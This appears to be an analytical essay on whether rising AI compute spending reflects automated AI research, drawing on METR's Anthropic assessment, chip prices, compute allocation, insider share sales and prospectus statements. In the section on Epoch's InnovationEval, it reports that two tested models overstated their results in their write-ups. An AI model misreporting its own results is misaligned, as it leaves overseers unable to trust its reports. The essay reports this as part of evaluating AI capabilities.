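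Todd saw a possible sign of this in early 2026. Compute prices had usually fallen by around 30% a year, but had just risen 30% in four months. On the old trend they would have fallen 11% in that time, so they were 46% above it. Todd asked whether this was a "blip" caused by Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products, which could do the coding a human does in an hour for 30 cents, and concluded it was too early to tell.

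The autumn rises make a blip less likely. But this argument applies to any valuable AI worker, whether a bank uses it to check loans or a lab uses it to design experiments. So even if Todd is right about the price, the argument can't distinguish research-driven spending from customer-driven spending.

Faster algorithmic progress could also push chip rents down. If a better algorithm lets one chip do the work of two, and people want only 50% more AI work at the lower price, they need a quarter fewer chips. Fierce Network reports that DeepSeek's efficient model raised fears of such a drop in demand in 2025. Rents rise only if people buy so much more AI work when it gets cheaper that they need more chips in total.

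Supply problems explain much of the rise in chip rents, even without any speed-up in research. Nvidia's finance chief described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in August, and the International Energy Agency expects the special memory in AI chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. By June, cloud companies had raised some AI computing prices by up to 34%, citing higher supply costs. A power shortage limits how many chips can run, even when there are plenty in warehouses. It also favours newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity, and B200 rents rose faster than H100 and A100 rents. But labs that wanted the best chips for research would have caused the same pattern.

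Customer demand is harder to judge because AI services have become cheaper while chips have become more expensive to rent. Labs charge businesses by the token, a small piece of text. Parekh reports that rents for B200 chips rose 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. To keep the same ratio of revenue to rent, a company renting chips and selling tokens at those prices would have needed each chip to produce 2.9 times as many tokens, a gain that software improvements rarely deliver in three months.

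Anthropic avoids much of this squeeze because it rents most of its chips on long contracts. But some renters in the spot market must get, or expect to get, more from an hour of computing than they would from selling tokens at those prices. They could be training models, selling something more valuable than tokens, or spending investors' money to win customers.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that use of AI has surged as tokens have become cheaper, but growth in business spending on it has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest because cheap models now do much of the work. Booming customer spending is therefore a less convincing explanation for the autumn's rents than it would have been in the spring, when Anthropic's revenue was growing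 much faster. But this doesn't make research the default explanation, because the memory and power shortages continued.

Chip rents will be better evidence when these shortages ease. If rents keep rising while the supply of chips with power to run them grows quickly, memory gets cheaper and customers spend no more than before, shortages and sales will no longer explain the increase. Labs would then be paying more either because their research had become more productive or because their investors believed it soon would.

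## Is AI speeding up research, and does the spending follow?

Chip rents, chip sales and data centre use can all rise for reasons unrelated to automated research. To find out whether AI is speeding up research, someone has to measure the research itself, and most of the data is inside the labs. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, got unusually deep access to one lab, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

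### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI for the work.

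The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Based on all its evidence, METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and says it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

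This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so its series includes models that the public never saw. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also rule out the argument that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

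A lab can improve its models by training them with more computing power or by finding better methods. METR could check the first explanation because it had Anthropic's figures for training compute. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was still growing, but steady growth can't explain a change of pace. If compute had quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have raised the score at about the same rate throughout.

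This leaves other inputs, such as hiring, training data and the chips on which researchers run experiments. The chips matter most for explaining the spending, because if Anthropic had greatly increased its experimental compute, that spending might have caused some of the acceleration rather than resulted from it.

### How much of it is AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. The pace is now 1.9 times its old level, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or 0.72, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates, and for the case in which AI accounts for only half of the increase.

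| Estimate of total acceleration | Pace with AI's part only, if AI caused 80% | Pace with AI's part only, if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

The 1.7 figure compares today's progress with the past. Subtracting AI's contribution of 0.72 from today's pace of 1.9 leaves 1.18, so Anthropic is moving 1.6 times as fast as it would today without AI.

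Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7, which surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A result this far above specialists' forecasts needs good evidence, and the best evidence is not public.

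Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. METR says much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so the full version might not settle the matter.

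Anthropic's public statements about how much AI had sped up its research were more cautious than its data. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want a striking result. Yet its public document in August said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR, using figures from the private version of the same document, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company inventing a speed-up to impress investors would be unlikely to understate it three months before selling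 shares.

### Ten times the labour?

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that a lab can partly substitute one for the other. On those assumptions, a lab that runs no extra experiments needs 4 to 9 times as much labour, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is that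 the lab needs about 10 times as much labour.

This fits the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that the gain from internal models is around 12 times. But such reports are weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

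If compute and labour are strong complements, even ten times the labour wouldn't be enough. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a lab with a fixed stock of experimental compute could never double its research effort, however many AI researchers it ran. So if METR is right, either the compute bottleneck is weaker than in that example or Anthropic is also running many more experiments.

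### Other explanations for the change of pace

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers the best challenge to METR's account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Scores at the frontier started rising about twice as fast that year, when labs introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem before answering by training with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts. In nostalgebraist's reading, the change was an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic had no comparable speedup until late 2025. Anthropic might simply have got the same benefit from RL a year later.

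This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models, since some of those developers had already sped up. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped in late 2025. OpenAI's faster pace lasted long after its break, so Anthropic's could too, even without AI's help. METR, which had seen internal data on RL, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check its reasons.

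Another commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's chart in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). One version has a single jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That figure rises to 1.69 if Mythos is allowed ten weeks to start helping researchers. dprkay thinks the acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. This effect is smaller than METR's but still large.

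Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it. One ranks it first among the causes and the other puts it in the top two. A third researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the words "non-AI factor".

The index also has problems. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. The 1.9 figure also depends on counting every point as an equal amount of progress. It understates the acceleration if points get harder to gain as scores rise, and overstates it if they get easier.

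New models will help decide between these explanations. A one-off gain from RL should put Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas help from AI should keep bending the line upwards as the AI improves. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174 on ECI, beating the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but warn that it is a single data point.

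### Can AI do research on its own?

Epoch AI tested this more directly in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which models try to invent a training method as good as one recently published by people. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Models that had never seen it ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still fell short of it.

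The test covers only one invention, and many good human researchers might also fail to match a particular published method. Still, a leading model's 2% result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI already does research by itself.

It is easier to reconcile with METR's findings. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life". An AI that never has a good idea of its own can still speed up a lab by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs for the people who have the ideas.

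InnovationEval mainly tests whether a model can come up with a new method. A researcher can be excellent at choosing which ideas to test but very bad at coming up with new ones. Models like this would speed up people's research without replacing them, as METR describes at Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report fast gains in public models' research-related abilities, but add that these are becoming harder to measure.

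### How labs divide their compute

If AI has made research more productive, a lab that wants faster progress should give research a larger share of its compute. Public figures allow only rough estimates of that share. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and development, including training. For Anthropic, we can make a rough estimate by subtracting the cost of serving customers from its compute and infrastructure expense.

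| Lab | Period | Share of compute spending not used to serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 71% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | 50-93% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 73% |

The range for 2025 is wide because only Anthropic's revenue and total compute expense are available for that period. If the compute for serving customers had cost as much as all of Anthropic's revenue, half the compute expense would have been left for everything else. If it had cost 15% of revenue, as in 2026, 93% would have been left. So Anthropic's research share could have risen or fallen a lot over the year.

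The amount spent is clearer than the share. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on compute that didn't serve customers. That is 2.8 times its total compute expense a year earlier, so its research spending almost certainly grew very quickly. Fast growth doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding on training compute, which is about whether growth sped up. Labs had already been increasing their compute rapidly for years.

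OpenAI already devoted most of its compute to research in 2024, when AI could do far less of the work. A high share of compute going to research today is therefore poor evidence that AI is automating that research.

The compute used to run AI researchers would be more revealing than the compute used for their experiments. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Reading from a chart that OpenAI published, dprkay found that spending per researcher roughly doubled between July 10 and August 15. It reached $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile of use, which would be almost $1.9 million over 250 working days. But the chart may use customer prices, and dprkay guesses that the computing costs OpenAI a tenth as much.

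A lab is unlikely to pay even $190,000 a year per heavy user for long if it gets nothing back. But the spending could grow for a while if managers merely believed AI was helping, or told staff to use it as much as possible.

### What labs could disclose

Some labs have begun to propose better measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers for each. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

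In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, Ho proposes tracking automation in a way modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each job. But counting automated tasks can be a misleading way to judge how much research has sped up. If AI does 90% of a lab's tasks instantly, but the other 10% used to take up half of everyone's time, research goes only twice as fast.

Training results avoid this problem because they measure what the research produced. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both want to use loss to help decide when labs should slow down, though Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks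 as the basis for a limit.

An outsider could use the same curves to check nostalgebraist's explanation. RL comes after pretraining, so better RL should raise benchmark scores without making pretraining loss fall faster. If loss had also begun to fall faster in late 2025, with training compute growing as before, late gains from RL couldn't be the full explanation. If loss hadn't begun to fall faster, AI could still be speeding up research, because it might be speeding up work on RL more than work on pretraining.

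*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for showing how AI companies use their chips. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose, convert usage on different chips to a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In an illustrative example that doesn't describe any real lab, 64% of compute goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% sits idle, with small shares for safeguards and other research.

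The scheme was designed to support a slowdown in which companies move compute away from making AI more capable, but its figures would be just as useful for explaining the spending. Quarterly figures would show whether a lab was taking compute away from paying customers. The logs would also separate AI models working inside the company from other research jobs. If the company published that detail, it could show how much compute the AI models doing research were using.

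Jobs that serve two purposes would be hard to classify in an audit. A safety experiment can produce a method that also makes models more capable, and Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research. They also note that a lab can serve a customer and later train a model on the conversation. Companies may also resist an audit. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work.

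### Which came first?

A research speed-up can explain only the part of the boom that came after it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

| Period | AI computing capacity | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Quarterly additions grow about sixfold | Code per Anthropic engineer is flat |
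| 2024 | Growth of about 2.5 times a year begins | Reasoning models speed up progress at OpenAI |
| 2025 | Same growth | Code per engineer starts to rise; Anthropic's AECI speeds up from October |
| 2026 | Same growth, possibly slowing | AI becomes the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, in METR's view |

At 2.5 times a year, quarterly additions would have grown about fivefold between the start of 2024 and October 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured began. Buyers had also ordered many of those chips months or years earlier, so that acceleration can't have started the boom. Customers or expectations must have started it, and the sixfold growth in 2023 came straight after ChatGPT showed how many people might want to use AI.

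AI may have helped researchers before METR's baseline ended. Code per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. But even if AI had been speeding up research from the start of 2025, the boom began two years earlier.

The dates are less informative about spending since October 2025. If the speed-up had brought in a wave of new orders, capacity should eventually grow faster than 2.5 times a year, but it is too early for most of those orders to show up. With waits of 12 to 15 months for large orders, a lab that noticed a speed-up in June 2026 would get its chips in the summer of 2027 or later. So far, Epoch AI finds no rise in the growth rate and some sign of slowing, though the slowing isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

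Spending and contracts respond sooner. The four hyperscalers' capex rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising an average of about 15% per quarter over the previous three. Anthropic signed its large contracts with Google and Amazon after its progress had sped up, and in the third quarter it paid $5.0 billion for compute at short notice. Research-driven spending would look like this. However, Anthropic's revenue was also 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and memory was getting more expensive. Because the speed-up and the sales growth came at the same time, we can't tell from the dates alone which of them Anthropic was responding to.

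METR's finding also covers only Anthropic. It might explain why that company wants more chips, but Amazon's and Meta's spending would need separate explanations. Amazon may be spending partly because Anthropic is a customer.

People who believe that a takeoff has begun could reply that the early spending was a response to automated research, which the builders foresaw and spent on in advance because data centres take years to plan.

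The builders probably didn't foresee the timing or size of the research speed-up, since even forecasters who specialize in the subject were surprised as late as November 2026. They may still have bought chips in anticipation of one, because even a modest chance of a large speed-up could have justified a lot of chips. But they could also have placed the early orders simply because they expected customers. Even if they were right about the speed-up, the spending was expectation-driven when they committed the money, because they would have cut it if they had stopped believing in the speed-up.

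Spending based on expectations would still affect what happens next if those expectations proved correct. Chips that Anthropic ordered in 2025 in the hope of faster research may now be speeding it up, in which case the company would want to keep them even if it expected no further improvement. Capacity could keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year throughout, and the total would not show when the reason for the growth changed.

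## What do insiders reveal by what they sell, sign and say?

Anthropic's staff can see much of the evidence that the company removed from METR's public report. They use new models before customers do, and some know how well the latest experiments are going. Outsiders can't check this information, but they can see some of what these insiders do with their money and what they sign.

A signal is better evidence if the sender would lose more by sending a false one. A researcher who exaggerates in an interview risks a little embarrassment, whereas one who puts their savings into their employer's shares could lose the money. The table ranks insiders' main signals roughly by how much a false one would hurt the sender, from least to most.

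| Signal | Cost of a false one | Other reasons to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, blog post or survey answer | Some loss of reputation, at most | Publicity, recruitment |
| Signed public letter | Perhaps trouble at work | Political views |
| Statement in a share prospectus | Lawsuits from investors | Attracting buyers, avoiding other lawsuits |
| Buying shares, or keeping ones they could sell | Their own money | Tax, loyalty |
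| Turning away profitable customers to free chips for research | Lost sales for as long as it lasts | Hopes for the next model |

### Do insiders sell before bad news?

Studies of American companies mostly find that insiders' purchases predict returns but their sales don't. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) covered every company on the three main American exchanges from 1975 to 1995. Purchases predicted higher returns, mainly at smaller companies, but sales didn't predict returns. *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003), which used data from a similar period, found that the shares insiders bought returned more than 6% a year above what was expected, while the shares they sold returned about as much as expected.

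Some insider sales may be more informative than average. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) separated insiders who traded in the same month year after year from those with no such routine. The routine trades did not predict returns. A portfolio that bought what the other insiders bought and bet against what they sold beat expectations by 0.82% a month, or about 10% a year. That figure combines purchases and sales. An observer also needs several years of trades to tell the two groups apart, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 19.

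These studies also measure share returns, which are a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up research. An insider could see a speed-up and still sell because they thought the share price was too high, or because they expected competition to pass the gains to customers.

### Why optimists sell

Suppose an employee has all their wealth in their employer's shares and thinks the price is equally likely to double or halve. On average they expect a gain of 25%. If each doubling of their wealth matters equally to them, they should still sell half the shares, because they would then end up with either 150% or 75% of their current wealth, instead of 200% or 50%. If they put the chance of doubling at 60%, they should still sell a fifth.

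So a sale by itself doesn't show pessimism. The fraction sold would be more informative if we knew how much risk the seller was willing to take, but we usually don't.

The date of a sale can also be misleading. American executives often sell through Rule 10b5-1 plans, which they set up in advance, when they have no inside information. The sales then go ahead whatever the executives learn later. In March 2025, for example, Nvidia's Jensen Huang adopted a plan to sell up to 6 million shares, less than 1% of his holding, by the end of that year. His sales that made headlines in the autumn therefore reflected a decision he had made in March.

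Rule 10b5-1 trading plans don't rule out selling on inside knowledge. Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009) found that sales under these plans tended to come before a company performed poorly. The SEC has since made directors and officers wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and selling.

### Who sold at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the public offering at $83 a share, or about $280 million apiece, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Their combined 23,648,646 shares equal the total Anthropic gives for all selling stockholders, so no other existing shareholder sold in the offering, although The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had described a plan to let existing holders sell.

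The founders probably chose the amount in dollars. A holding of 3,378,378 shares comes to almost exactly $250 million at $74 a share, the middle of the price range that Anthropic had published on November 10. Seven people selling the same round sum seem more likely to be following a joint agreement than acting on their own forecasts.

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about 1.4% of their stake, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026) reports. Under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing, they can't sell the next 29% until about May 2027. Because they weren't free to sell more, the small size of the sale doesn't suggest confidence.

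What they do then will be better evidence. They don't need their ordinary shares to keep control, because Anthropic gave their jointly owned company a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Large sales would still be ambiguous. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. A founder who expected a takeoff soon might sell to start giving quickly.

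One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offering price, for about $5 million. The academic studies found insider purchases informative, but this one was also an obvious bargain. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that unofficial markets pointed to a gain of around 27% before trading opened. Liddell could have bought for the expected gain, without any view on automated research.

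Employees have even more reason to diversify than most investors, because they depend on the same company for their pay. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff hold equity worth $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. Employees can also lose money by waiting to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

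On the first day of trading, Anthropic's current and former employees, consultants and non-founder directors and officers could sell a combined 315 million shares at most. Outsiders don't know how many they sold. Officers and directors have to report their trades, and none had reported a sale on the market by November 26, but ordinary employees don't have to report theirs. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that 857 million shares changed hands that day, which is consistent with staff selling all the shares they were allowed to, or none.

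More lock-ups end on December 15 and on several dates in early 2027. The share price may fall around those dates just because buyers expect more shares to come on the market, so a fall wouldn't show that staff had lost faith in the company.

Sales at private labs are even harder to follow. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, less than the company had authorised, according to press reports. They might have held on to shares because they were confident in the company, but outsiders couldn't see who had declined to sell or what else they owned.

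### What Anthropic told investors about AI improving AI

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double. To judge this, Anthropic compares the present pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it made before it had that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

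In about two weeks, Anthropic twice changed its account of how close it was to this threshold. The table draws on Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and on Rijo's report on the first amendment.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had missed one in the past until afterwards; it "may imminently meet" the threshold; it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it |
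| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

The last of these doesn't necessarily mean that a takeoff has begun, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it either observes or expects. In the filing, Anthropic said it was relying on expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

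If this determination led Anthropic to buy chips, expectations would be driving part of that spending, because the company would be relying on models it hadn't yet finished.

Benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, so a safety policy that required proof might take effect too late. But making the determination without waiting for proof also makes it less useful for explaining today's spending. Anthropic also told investors that AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". That statement is about the present, so it is better evidence for research-driven spending, but it gives no figure for the acceleration.

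People with access to much more evidence were unsure too. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. By November, Cotra thought METR's new findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### Liability and the wish to sell

Lying in a prospectus can be expensive. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy in a public offering can sue the company over a material false statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price entirely because of one false statement, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares could claim about $47 billion. The usual legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

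This makes an invented speed-up unlikely. A cautious exaggeration is easier to imagine, because "may imminently meet" is hard to prove false. Even if the speed-up did not arrive on time, a court would generally have to ask whether Anthropic believed the statement and had a reasonable basis for it.

Liability also gives companies a reason to warn of events they think are only fairly likely. If Anthropic had not warned investors about the acceleration and it later led to costly safety measures, they could have sued. Warning them about an acceleration that never came would have carried much less legal risk.

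In most of a prospectus, a company wants to impress investors but holds back for fear of lawsuits. In this passage, both motives favoured disclosure. 杨 (2026) points out in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the passage drew attention to Anthropic's technical lead while warning that faster research could bring new safety constraints and slow its business.

The way Anthropic released the news suggests that it wasn't purely salesmanship. The determination appeared in the November 10 amendment, on the day Anthropic published its price range, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company trying to excite investors would probably have publicized it more. Meeting the threshold also triggers promises Anthropic has made, such as to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats. These promises make the statement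 more burdensome than an interview, though much of that work might have been worth doing anyway.

### Interviews, surveys and letters

Anthropic had made similar statements less formally before the prospectus appeared. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026), co-founder Jack Clark discussed Anthropic's promise to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work. In June, Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI could not yet design and develop its successor by itself. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares.

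A company that calls for everyone to slow down may be sincere, but it gives up little while nobody does. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would take most other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did too. Anthropic would give up much more by stopping alone, although that would be better evidence of how dangerous it thought its research was than of why it had bought chips.

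In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for tools that could slow their employer down would have been risky for anyone who only wanted a higher share price, so the letter is decent evidence that the signatories took automated research seriously. It doesn't show how fast research was going in July, since people may want such tools ready before they need them.

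Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October, reports that 91% of the employees who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. Seeing an unreleased model helps employees predict that future, but doesn't make their predictions certain.

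Staff may also have been more optimistic than other people before they joined. People who expect little from AI have less reason to work at an AI lab, and employees who lose their optimism may leave. Asking the same employees every few months how long specific research tasks took them would give better evidence about the present. Anthropic could compare their answers with its records. If their expectations rose only after their work had sped up, that would suggest they were learning from experience rather than repeating an old belief.

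Insiders can be honest and well informed about their own work and still be wrong about what it will lead to. Telecom executives who kept their shares until the crash had often believed the traffic forecasts. A lab's managers could likewise see code being written faster, expect a takeoff, and order chips for it. If the takeoff never came, those orders would have been driven by expectations.

### What would be harder to fake

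A lab could give up profitable sales to free up chips for its researchers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid almost $7 for every dollar it cost to serve them, so moving a dollar's worth of chips from paying customers to research would cost it about $7 of revenue. Few managers would do that for long just to impress outsiders.

Outsiders could see part of this. Customers would notice tighter usage limits, higher prices or a finished model that the lab didn't sell, but a chip shortage or a safety problem could produce the same signs, and customers couldn't see where the chips had gone. Anthropic must now publish quarterly accounts, so if sales fell while compute costs kept rising, investors would at least know to ask why. The third-quarter evidence points against this, since Anthropic cut prices and rented expensive extra computing at short notice.

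A lab might also change whom it hires. If AI could do most of the coding and run most experiments, the lab might recruit fewer software engineers and compete harder for the few people who are best at choosing what to test. Outsiders can follow job advertisements and total headcount, but advertisements don't show how many people a lab hires or what work they do. A fall in hiring could also be ordinary cost-cutting, unless spending on research compute was rising at the same time.

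Continued hiring of engineers would be evidence that AI hasn't replaced them, but not evidence against a large speed-up. If each engineer can direct AI systems that do several people's work, another engineer may be worth more to the lab than before.
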